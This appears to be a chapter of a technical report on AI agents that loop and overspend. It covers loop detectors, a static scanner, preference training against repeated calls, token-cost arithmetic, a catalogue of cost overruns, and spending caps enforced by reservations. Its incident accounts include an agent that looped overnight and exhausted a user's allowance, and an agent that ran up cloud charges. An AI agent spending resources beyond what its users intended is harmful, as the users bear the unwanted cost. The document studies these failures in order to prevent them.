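A detector that treats similar calls as repeats could catch reworded searches, but agents often make near-duplicate calls in tasks they go on to solve. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such calls made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions when it kept its full history, so the detector would flag nearly half of its steps.

Alternation, where the agent changes a tool's arguments and then changes them straight back, is a better warning sign. It occurred in 3.3% of tasks, and the odds of failure were 3.10 times as high in those tasks as in the others. That is only about ten tasks in 300, so the ratio is uncertain.

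A language model can also judge whether the run is making progress. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, combines this with simpler checks. Its code declarations (Google, 2025) show that the detector stores the last tool call and a repetition count, checks for repeated sentences and queries a model at intervals.

The model often mistook useful work, such as adding the same header to many files, for a loop. SandyTao520 (2026) gave four causes in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*. The model did not receive the user's request, so it could not tell that the user wanted the repetition. Its instructions were vague, they did not tell it to compare arguments, and the checks started too early and ran too often.

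The revised version includes the user's request and lists exceptions for work on many files. It also moves the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthens the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. The simpler check still catches identical calls early, but an agent that keeps rewording the same search can now run for 40 turns before the model checks it. The developers tested that the request reaches the model, but did not publish false-alarm rates from before or after the change.

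*AgentLoop* (2026) defines progress in terms of the user's request. The system turns the request into slots, the pieces of information that the answer needs, and tracks which ones the agent has filled. If Alex asks for Project X's deadline and budget, there are two slots. After each round, the controller checks whether the latest calls brought new evidence, then lets the agent continue, has it write an answer or ends the run. The agent may call the same tool again. The method could stop an agent whose fifth search returns new but irrelevant emails, provided the system has identified the slots correctly.

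### Finding loops before deployment

These detectors act after the agent has begun to repeat itself. A developer can also search the agent's code for unbounded feedback paths before anyone runs it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program that does this in five steps (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"):

1. It extracts the parts of the code that matter for loops, including model and tool calls, retries, conditions for continuing, limits and updates to stored data. It also recognises loops that a framework creates, for example when a developer connects two steps of a workflow in a circle.
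2. It builds a graph of these parts, with an arrow wherever the program can go from one to another.
3. It finds the strongly connected components of the graph, which are groups of parts that can all reach one another. Each group contains at least one cycle.
4. It keeps the cycles that an agent can enter and that contain a costly call or make stored data grow. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
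5. It has a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, review the remaining cases and discard any that are harmless, such as test code. The model can remove cases but not add them.

One of the failures was in bisheng, an open-source project. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason == "tool_calls":
    reply  = model(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
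    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            add reply and search arguments to messages
        else:
            break
```

The cycle runs from the model call to the list of messages and back to the model call. It ends only when the model stops requesting searches, and each round makes the next query longer. The `break` leaves only the inner loop, so IAL-Scan finds no limit that covers the cycle.

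The scan of 6,549 projects produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six cases did have a limit, but in a place that IAL-Scan failed to connect with the cycle, such as a framework's default setting. The confirmed failures followed these patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
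| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Calling tools until the model stops asking for them | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, or an evaluator that sends work back | 5 | 4 |

Many of these loops begin as reasonable error handling. When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for "a real output" and queries the model again. If the answers stay empty, nothing in the code stops the retries. The LiteRAG project similarly requests a new plan until it gets one it can read.

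Codex, a general coding agent, found fewer of the failures than IAL-Scan. Using the same model and with three minutes for each project, it found 50 of the 68. It raised 140 alerts, compared with 74 from IAL-Scan, and used about 34 times as many tokens. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects tested.

This comparison favours IAL-Scan, because it uses the 68 failures that IAL-Scan had found, in projects where it had already raised a candidate. When the researchers checked the extra alerts from Codex and from a simpler method that gave the model one file at a time, they found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures, and nobody knows how many all three methods missed. In three runs, IAL-Scan reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, because the language model discarded different cases each time.

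The confirmation shows that the code lacks a limit, but it doesn't show that any of these agents has ever looped without stopping. IAL-Scan handles only Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. It excludes floods of network traffic, prompts designed to make a single model call expensive, and agents that make no progress for reasons that the code doesn't show. This definition of failure therefore leaves out an agent that wastes 50 steps on reworded searches before reaching its step limit. The share of affected projects, 47 of 6,549 or 0.7%, is weak evidence of how often agents loop in practice.

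### Responding to a detected loop

Chen and colleagues tested several responses to loops on Qwen3-8B, using 300 programming tasks and summarised histories. A duplicate blocker refused any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. In the other responses, once a detector found that the agent was stuck, the harness ended the run, reminded the model that it was repeating itself, or prompted it to criticise its own behaviour before continuing. The last two rows show a version of the model trained to avoid loops.

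| Response | Runs with an executed loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.00 | 23.9 |
| Blocker | 5.7 | 25.3 | 14.71 | 24.9 |
| End the run | 57.3 | 21.7 | 13.08 | 21.6 |
| Reminder | 58.7 | 23.7 | 14.85 | 23.2 |
| Self-criticism | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.62 | 24.1 |
| Training | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.67 | 12.7 |
| Training and blocker | 1.3 | 27.7 | 4.84 | 12.8 |

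The blocker prevented almost all repeated calls from running, but the model still proposed them in about as many tasks, 71.3% with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The model has to write each refused call in full, so the blocker saved no tokens. It would be more useful where running a tool again is expensive or has lasting effects, such as sending the same email twice.

Returning an old result is also dangerous for polls. If the blocker answers every status check with the first "pending", the agent can never find out that the job is done. OpenRouter also warns that a model can retry a blocked call forever unless developers set a stopping point for the run.

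Ending the run saved about 10% of the tokens, but the share of tasks solved fell by 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance with 300 tasks. The harness ended a run only after it had found a loop, so the share of runs with a loop did not fall.

Reminders did little in this test, but *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses with open models, reports better results. Its model often failed to recognise that a task was complete and kept repeating a tool call. When the harness detected a loop, it made the model write a summary instead. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop stopped 12 times.

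The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues counted every run that contained a loop, even if the reminder ended it, while RADAgent's developers counted whether the loop stopped. RADAgent's model had also finished its work and only needed to write an answer, whereas an agent stuck halfway through a task has to find a different next step. RADAgent's success rate is only a rough guide, because it comes from so few cases and there is no count of the loops that would have stopped without a reminder.

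Many harnesses try a mild response first. Koda tells the model to take a step back, then stops the run if it detects a loop again. OpenClaw starts with warnings and later blocks calls. OpenRouter can also run one turn on a stronger model before returning to the cheaper one, and it limits the number of such turns per conversation.

Asking a person makes sense when the agent lacks information that the person has, such as whether the mail server will be back in five minutes. It doesn't help if nobody is there to answer, as in an overnight run. The designer also has to decide whether a reply resets the count. When OpenHands runs interactively, it ignores everything before the user's last message, so any reply resets the count. OpenRouter lets a new message restart a stopped run but keeps the streaks, so it quickly catches a model that goes back to the same call.

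### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, changes the model instead of the harness. It learns from runs in which the agent looped and later did something else:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and find each looping action.
2. Find the first later action in the same run that is a different call and not itself a looping action.
3. Make a pair in which the looping action is the wrong choice and the later action is the right one, both in the situation just before the looping action.
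4. Train the model to prefer the right choice in each pair.

In the earlier example of an agent searching a grid for servers, the wrong choice is to search again and the right choice is to mark the server as visited. The method doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs.

The training uses direct preference optimisation. Let x be the history, y⁺ the right choice and y⁻ the wrong one. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action and π₀ is the probability from the original model, training minimises

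−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the right choice gains probability relative to the wrong one. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the right choices, without the wrong ones for comparison, 37.7% of runs still contained a loop, compared with 6.1% for the full method.

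The trained model's runs might be shorter only because it gives up sooner. Chen and colleagues looked at the 164 tasks on which it answered within four steps on average. Both the original and the trained model succeeded in 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, but the original took 13.0 steps and the trained model took 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate is −6.3 to +6.1 percentage points, so a moderate drop in success is still possible.

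Stronger training can make an agent give up. With a higher learning rate, loops fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent took only 1.60 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose that after a summary, every action has at least a probability δ of being a looping action, because the agent can't tell what it has already done. If it makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, the average number of actions after the first summary is at most

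ε/δ

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is two actions. To loop less than this allows, the agent has to act less or get better at recognising what it has already done, so a low loop rate is hard to interpret without the number of steps and the success rate.

Training also removed some useful repeats. Looping actions fell from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%, and repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. When a retry was reasonable and the record of the earlier call was still available, the original model retried 51.7% of the time and the trained model 36.1%.

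The benefit depends on the task. Chen and colleagues trained another version with additional examples from household simulations and terminal work. It solved 30.3% of the programming tasks, with loops in 10.1% of runs. On a web research benchmark, loops fell from 22.4% to 1.2% of runs and accuracy stayed the same. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, loops fell only from 96.5% to 83.5% of runs, and the share of tasks solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

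Training requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. They have to rely on the harness instead. A blocker in the harness can prevent repeated calls, but the company still pays for the model to propose them.

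## What a run costs, and how runs overspend

Companies that rent out models charge for the text a model reads and writes, so an agent can run up a bill without executing a single tool call. To limit spending, a harness has to count something, and every unit it could count leaves something out:

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | rounds of the agent loop | how much text each round processes |
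| Tool calls | operations the harness executes | the cost of the model, and price differences between tools |
| Tokens | text the model reads and writes | charges from tools, and price differences between kinds of token |
| Time | how long the run has lasted | how fast it spends |
| Money | the bill itself | charges that nobody has reported yet |

A time limit is useful when an agent is waiting for a job that never finishes. It would have helped less with the accounting agent in Churchill's story, which did its damage in under an hour.

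Token counts understate a run's cost when the tools are expensive. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent ran up charges for cloud services, which a token count doesn't include. InfoQ (2026) adds that cloud billing alerts arrive about a day after the spending, too late for a harness that relies on them to prevent it.

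### The cost formula

The cost of a run is the sum of what its model calls and its tool calls cost:

C = Σₜ (a·xₜ + b·yₜ + c·zₜ) + Σⱼ qⱼ

In model call t, the model reads xₜ new input tokens and yₜ cached ones, and writes zₜ output tokens. The provider has recently processed the cached tokens and can reuse them at a discount. The prices per new input, cached and output token are a, b and c respectively, and qⱼ is the charge for tool call j. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge separately for writing text to the cache.

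Suppose the prices are $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens. A call that reads 2,000 new tokens and 50,000 cached ones and writes 500 then costs

$0.0060 + $0.0150 + $0.0075 = $0.0285

The cached text is the largest item, although each token of it is the cheapest.

The first sum has to include every model call, not only those that choose the next action. It covers calls to quarantined models, to judges that check outgoing messages and to models that summarise the history, as well as repeated attempts after errors. It also covers calls made by sub-agents, which the first agent starts to handle parts of its task. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, notes that coordination between agents can multiply token use without a matching gain in quality.

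Output also includes the intermediate thoughts that reasoning models write, which providers charge for even when they don't return them. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the volume of the visible answer.

### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

In the basic agent loop, the harness sends the model the whole conversation at every step. Let S be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, and suppose each step adds d tokens to the history. Step t then reads S + (t − 1)d tokens, and a run of T steps reads

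TS + d(0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = TS + dT(T − 1)/2

With S = 5,000 and d = 2,000, a 50-step run reads 2.7 million tokens, which costs $8.10 at $3 per million. A 100-step run reads 10.4 million tokens and costs $31.20. Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the cost because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

A loop therefore costs more the later it happens. If the agent wastes its first ten steps, it reads 140,000 tokens, which cost $0.42. If it wastes steps 91 to 100 instead, it reads 1.94 million tokens, which cost $5.82. Both loops count as ten steps toward a cap on the number of steps.

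### Caching and summarising

Caching lowers the price of text the model has already read. Khan puts cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, so if the cache works perfectly, each piece of text costs full price the first time the model reads it and a tenth of that afterwards.

Summarising lowers the amount of text. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a summary of 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000. No step then reads more than 53,000 tokens, so the cost grows roughly in line with the number of steps. The table compares the input costs of the example run, including the text that the summarising model reads at full price:

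| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cache | $8.10 | $31.20 |
| Full history, cached | $1.09 | $3.67 |
| Summaries, no cache | $4.80 | $10.20 |
| Summaries, cached | $1.07 | $2.19 |

At these lengths, caching saves more than summarising, but the cost of a cached run still more than triples when the run doubles in length. Adding summaries to a cached run of 50 steps saves two cents, and writing the two summaries would cost more than that. At 100 steps, the summaries save more than they cost.

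Summaries can also affect how many steps the agent takes. OpenAI recommends them partly because a shorter, more focused prompt should improve tool calls and reduce retries. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, summaries made most models loop more often, and each repeated call uses up some of the saving.

Real caches also miss. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, changing the model or its effort setting mid-conversation can make the cache useless. *Agent’s own prior output is the #1 uncached cost driver at 35.2%*, a forum post by a user of a coding agent, gives the token counts for one conversation of 2,422 steps. The model read 276 million tokens from the cache and 44 million at full price. The post's figures imply only about 3.3 million tokens of new text, so most of the 44 million was probably old text missing from the cache.

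The post puts output at 1.6% of the cost, but it prices an output token the same as an uncached input token. If an output token costs five times as much, output's share is about 7.5%, still far below input's.

### The same task at different prices

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs on eight models from 2025. Each model attempted 500 programming tasks four times in OpenHands, which sent the full history at every step. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code. Steady additions to the history make the total input grow quadratically, though Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential. They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase, from planning to final checks.

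The cost of a task was hard to predict. When the same model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and token use differed by up to a factor of 30. Human estimates of difficulty helped predict cost only a little. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

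The models were also poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues had each one inspect the code and estimate its use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all the models tended to guess too low. For two of the older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. *TokenCast* (2026) instead forecasts the remaining token use while the agent works, and updates the forecast after each call without querying a model again.

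Runs that cost more were not much more likely to succeed. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two most expensive showed no clear further improvement. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often, though some of this repetition may have been useful.

The models also used more tokens on tasks they failed. All the models solved the same 230 tasks and failed another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on an unsolved task than on a solved one, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Hard tasks need more work, but both models had the same tasks, so the difference suggests that some models are much slower to give up.

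### A catalogue of overruns

Khan catalogued reports of agents that had spent more than their users intended, in a paper that also presents a software library for enforcing budgets. The catalogue covers 21 open-source projects and runs from 2023 to April 2026. Khan searched the projects' public issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 described a loss, a specific cause or a gap that the developers acknowledged.

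Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns. The others are 28 acknowledged gaps in the software, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. The paper sorts all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of cost | 22 |
| Growth of the context | 13 |
| Costs multiplied by stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 |
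| Sub-agents spending in parallel | 11 |
| Settings lost on the way to the model's provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The largest documented loss, which a single user reported, was about $2,150. A costly accident inside a company, such as the $50,000 one Churchill describes, would not normally appear in a public issue tracker.

The second group matters because people can't react to costs they don't see. Fortune (2026) reports that the head of Maxio, whose agent wasted $1,000 in a weekend, had set his prepaid account to add another $1,000 whenever it ran out. A cost display can also mislead. According to Anthropic, earlier versions of Claude Code overstated a tool server's share because they attributed every request after the first call to that server.

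### What the counts can support

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects, but not how often they happen. A project could qualify because its users had already complained about costs, and Khan then searched for more complaints. Calculating a frequency would also require a denominator, such as the number of runs, which issue trackers don't record. Khan makes no claim about frequency and warns against reading a trend into the yearly counts, because the number of agent projects grew over the same period.

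To check whether the search had created the pattern, Khan chose 20 more projects by popularity alone and read 186 of their issues. Twelve of these projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify. This suggests that the overruns are not limited to the first 21 projects, but only one person classified the reports, and more than half still lacked evidence from the full discussion.

Khan also observes that no entry describes an overrun that someone stopped before any user had paid. A catalogue of complaints would be unlikely to include such a case, so its absence is only weak evidence of how well existing safeguards work.

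The sizes of the mechanism groups are uncertain as well. Two people sorted the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement on the mechanism groups was only moderate, at 0.44. One report asked for a way to turn off retries after a timeout because the software ignored the setting for it, which makes it both a retry loop and a lost setting. The raters agreed well on poor visibility of cost (0.78) and reasonably well on images and other media (0.65). The paper contradicts itself by also stating, in a passage on its limitations, that no second person rated the groups. Either way, the count of 27 retry loops is rough.

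Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's statement or a feature request. But the figure of 63 confirmed overruns comes from a separate grouping, and readers can't recompute it from those labels.

### Three runs that overspent

Two of the incidents in Khan's catalogue and a later one from a user forum began with attempts to keep the conversation short.

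One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days. Khan attributes this to a compaction loop, in which the harness keeps summarising the history without advancing the run. The developers fixed the fault two days after the report, but a second entry in the catalogue describes the same pattern and refers to at least ten similar reports. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now checks for one form of the problem, and stops summarising and shows an error if a file or a tool's output immediately refills the context several times in a row.

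The second incident involved Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. In its memory feature, a separate model called the observer replaces older messages with short notes. According to Mastra, the current version starts doing this once the history passes 30,000 tokens. In runs with many tool calls, a single call to the observer reached up to 2 million tokens. At $3 per million, that call would cost $6, about as much as the first 43 steps of the example run without a cache. A counter that included only the main agent's calls would have left out this cost.

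In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user describes asking Codex for a small change to an existing project and leaving it to run overnight. Codex announced what it would change, the harness shortened the history, and Codex announced much the same changes again. It sometimes returned to work it had already finished. By morning it had used up the user's weekly allowance.

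## Enforcing a spending cap

A cap on that single Codex run could have ended the loop long before morning and left most of the weekly allowance for other work. The harness enforces a cap by counting what the run has spent and comparing the total with a fixed limit. How well this works depends on when the harness makes the comparison, how well it can predict the price of a call, and whether one counter records all spending.

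### Checking after a call or reserving before it

Suppose a run has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.95, and the next model call will cost $0.30. The simplest harness checks the total spent after each call. The total is still below the cap, so the harness makes the next call, which raises the total to $1.25. The harness then stops the run, $0.25 over the cap.

A harness can instead set the money aside first, which is a reservation:

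1. Before a call, it estimates the most that the call can cost.
2. It adds this estimate to the money already spent and to the reservations for calls still in progress. If the sum exceeds the cap, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, it records the estimate as a reservation and makes the call.
4. When the call returns, it replaces the reservation with the actual charge, which frees the money that the call did not use.

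In the example, $0.95 plus $0.30 exceeds $1.00, so the harness refuses the call and the run ends at $0.95.

The cost estimate for a model call covers its input and output. The harness already has the input, so it can count or estimate the tokens, and it can set a maximum length for the output. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 50,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens can cost up to $0.15 + $0.06 = $0.21.

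If an agent makes one call at a time and its spending is checked after each call, it can exceed the cap by at most the price of one call. This hardly matters when a call costs a few cents, but a single call to Mastra's observer could cost $6.

### Why a reserved cap should hold

Let B be the cap, S the charges so far and R the total of the outstanding reservations. The harness makes a call with estimate r only if

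S + R + r ≤ B

Starting the call adds r to R, so S + R is still at most B. When the call finishes at an actual cost of c, the harness removes r from R and adds c to S. If c ≤ r, the sum S + R does not rise. Spending therefore never exceeds B, however many calls the model requests. The argument has three premises:

1. The harness meters every charge.
2. The estimate for each call is at least its actual cost.
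3. Everything that spends money uses the same counter.

Khan proves a similar result for a software library called Token Budgets, and adds that prices must stay the same during the run.

### Three sub-agents and one counter

The third premise can fail even when all the sub-agents appear to share a counter. Suppose the cap is $1.00, the run has spent $0.60, and the agent starts three sub-agents at the same time. Each reads the counter, finds $0.40 left, and makes a call that costs $0.35. All three read the counter before any of them records its spending, so the total is

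$0.60 + 3 × $0.35 = $1.65

This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which concurrent steps run. Checking before the call does not prevent it, because each sub-agent correctly finds that $0.35 is less than $0.40. *Agent libOS* therefore distinguishes a preflight check from a reservation, and only the reservation holds money.

There are several ways to prevent the race:

- **A locked counter:** A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time use the counter, so that checking and reserving become a single step. The first sub-agent reserves $0.35, which leaves $0.05, and the harness refuses the other two. The run ends at $0.95.
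- **A split budget:** The harness divides the remaining $0.40 before the sub-agents start, which gives each about $0.13. None of them can spend another's share, but here none can afford its call either.
- **Ownership types:** In the programming language Rust, the compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The program can use a value of an affine type at most once. Token Budgets makes each budget such a value, so a program that uses the same budget twice does not compile.

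In outline, a program that uses Token Budgets looks like this:

```
left, right = split(budget)
start(agent_1, left)
start(agent_2, right)
spend(budget, 0.35)      # compile error: budget was already used
```

Spending works the same way as splitting. It uses up the old budget and returns a new, smaller one, so a programmer cannot accidentally keep a copy with the old amount.

### What the race test found

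Khan tested these remedies with three simultaneous sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Each call cost $0.00023, against an estimate of $0.00031. The locked Rust version used a shorter prompt, so its calls were cheaper.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock, Python | $0.00060 | 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock, Python | $0.00060 | 1 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
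| Lock, Rust | $0.00060 | 1 | $0.00001 | 0 of 30 |
| Split, Rust | $0.00060 | 0 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split, Rust | $0.00100 | 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

The three disciplined designs never exceeded the cap, but at the lower cap they did so by refusing work. The split budget gave each sub-agent $0.00020, less than the estimate for one call, so nothing ran. The locked Python version ran one sub-agent, although two calls at their actual price would have fit under the cap. In the last row, the cap was high enough for all three calls, so the version without a lock would also have stayed under it.

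The 30 runs of each version were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. They show that the race happens in this program, but not how often in practice. A separate test with varying randomness is better evidence that reserving works. In 160 runs on two models, Token Budgets never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did as well as the library, with no overshoot in 30 runs. The ownership types help when a programmer forgets the lock. Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. Most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such types, so their developers have to get the lock right themselves.

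When sub-agents run on different servers, a lock or a type inside one program doesn't help. The sub-agents need a central service that grants each server a temporary share of the budget. Khan sketches such a service but does not evaluate it.

### Dividing a budget by contract

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats a budget as part of an agreement between agents. A contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent can delegate part of its work through further contracts, but their budgets must total no more than its own.

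The coordinating agent first sets aside a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. It can then divide the rest in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part:

bⱼ = (B − reserve) × wⱼ / Σ w

If $0.10 of a $1.00 budget is held in reserve, three sub-agents with difficulty weights of 3, 2 and 1 get $0.45, $0.30 and $0.15. When one finishes, its unused money returns to a shared pool. This reduces the waste of a fixed split, where one sub-agent can run out while another has money left over.

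The contracts, as Ye and Tan describe them, check spending after each action because the exact token count is known only when a call ends. They can block the next call but can't stop one already in progress. In one trial, a research agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan still report no violations in 50 trials because they checked whether the assigned budgets added up correctly, not whether each agent stayed within its own. Khan tested a later version of Ye and Tan's software, which blocked calls before they started, and found no overshoot.

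Ye and Tan also compared agents with and without contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the pair used an average of 34,606 tokens and solved 60.0%. The difference of five solved problems could be due to chance.

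The token cap probably contributed little to this, since average use was far below 50,000 tokens. The contracts also halved the maximum number of rounds and showed the agents how much budget they had left, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

### The price of a safe estimate

The second premise requires estimates that are never too low, which makes most of them too high. Token Budgets uses the number of bytes in a request as an upper limit on the number of tokens. For Anthropic's models it doubles this figure, because the worst undercount Khan observed was a factor of 1.88, on requests with complicated tool descriptions.

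By default, the library reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost of a call. Across 5,190 calls, the reservation averaged 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very high estimates. A version that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens lowered the median to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

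In one of Khan's tests, a high cost estimate stopped an agent before it had spent its budget. The agent had a cap of $0.05 and 40 small tasks. It completed 22 for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18. The average task had cost about $0.0018, but the library reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104 per task. Only $0.0096 remained, so the library refused the next task even though the money would have covered about five more.

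High estimates matter more when many calls run at once, because each call holds its full reservation until it returns. They also matter for prepaid accounts. Khan calculates that a company with 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would have to set aside $3,000 a day instead of $500.

Estimates that are too low let spending exceed the cap. When Khan replaced the byte count with a rougher formula, spending reached 168% of the cap on an Anthropic model and 153% on a Llama model.

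Reasoning models write hidden text, which makes their output hard to estimate. Khan warns that the maximum output length may not limit this text, and excludes reasoning models from the proof. Reservations that allowed for the hidden text were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. A provider's limit on the hidden text is a better control. A limit of 1,024 tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. If a provider's maximum output length does cover the hidden text, the proof's premise holds, but the harness must reserve for the whole length even though most calls will use much less.

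### Charges that the counter misses

Token Budgets replaces each reservation with the charge that the provider reports, so it depends on the provider to report honestly and completely. Even an honest provider's figures can be wrong or missing. If a program cancels an answer while the model is still writing it, for example, the final usage figures may never arrive. Khan also cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage figures from users of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents.

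Khan simulated runs with a cap of $0.02 and a provider that underreported its charges. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded the cap, by 14% on average. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by 138% on average. In the second case, comparing the counter with the true bill every three calls reduced the overruns to 593 runs and 23%. But few harnesses could make that comparison, because bills can take a day to arrive. Keeping the full reservation on the counter, instead of replacing it with the reported charge, would avoid the problem but stop runs much earlier.

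The counter also has to include charges from tools, such as the cloud services in the DN42 scan. A harness can reserve money for a tool with a known price per call, but it can't do so reliably for a call that starts a server, because the server keeps costing money until someone turns it off.

### Step limits and proxies

Developers more often rely on limits that their tools already provide. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK let developers limit the number of steps, under names such as recursion limit, maximum iterations and maximum turns. Ye and Tan found that all eight frameworks they examined had limits on steps and time, but none had a limit on spending.

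A proxy can enforce a spending limit outside the agent. LiteLLM, for example, passes requests from agents to model providers and keeps a budget for each access key. A program inside the harness can also enforce a limit through a callback, a function that runs after each model call and adds up the cost.

Khan tested each of these mechanisms on the same faulty task, in which an agent kept retrying a database query. The table shows average spending as a percentage of a $0.0054 cap.

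| Mechanism | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118 | 881 |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80 | 1,395 |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32 | 908 |
| Cost callback | 116 | 168 |
| LiteLLM proxy | 105 | 168 |
| Token Budgets | 12 | 0 |

The step limits were not designed to control spending. With the same four-turn limit in AutoGen, another toolkit, runs spent 32% of the cap on one model and 908% on the other. The callback and the proxy do track spending, but they check it after each call, so the call that crosses the cap still goes through. Token Budgets stayed within the cap on Claude Haiku by refusing the first call, so the agent did no work.

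A step counter can also miss failed calls. None of CrewAI's ten runs on a Llama model finished, because the model produced malformed tool calls. CrewAI's retries ran out before the agent reached its iteration limit.

Anthropic offers companies a gateway that limits each developer's spending per day, week or month. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, the gateway refuses a developer's next request only after they pass the cap, so spending can exceed the limit. It estimates the cost itself rather than using the provider's bill.

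### Limits at the provider

A provider can enforce a spending limit that no fault in the agent's code can bypass. The current rules appear in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* and the documentation for AWS Budgets, Amazon's cost-tracking service. A separate rule for caps in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, appears in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

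| Control | What happens at the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | sends a notification; requests continue | does not stop spending |
| OpenAI hard limit | requests fail | spending can go slightly over |
| Anthropic monthly cap | requests fail until the next month | none stated |
| Google Cloud spend cap | new requests fail; current ones finish | not instant |
| Gemini cap in AI Studio | monthly limit on a project's spending | about 10 minutes |
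| Mistral workspace limit | suspends access until the next month | none stated |
| AWS cost budget | sends an alert | data updated every 8–12 hours |

A ten-minute delay matters little for a monthly budget, but an agent in a loop can spend a lot in that time. If the accounting agent in Churchill's story ran up its $50,000 within an hour, it spent more than $8,000 every ten minutes on average. Google holds the customer responsible for any overspending during the delay. Khan notes that AWS can also cut off a service automatically when a budget runs out, but only after new cost data arrives.

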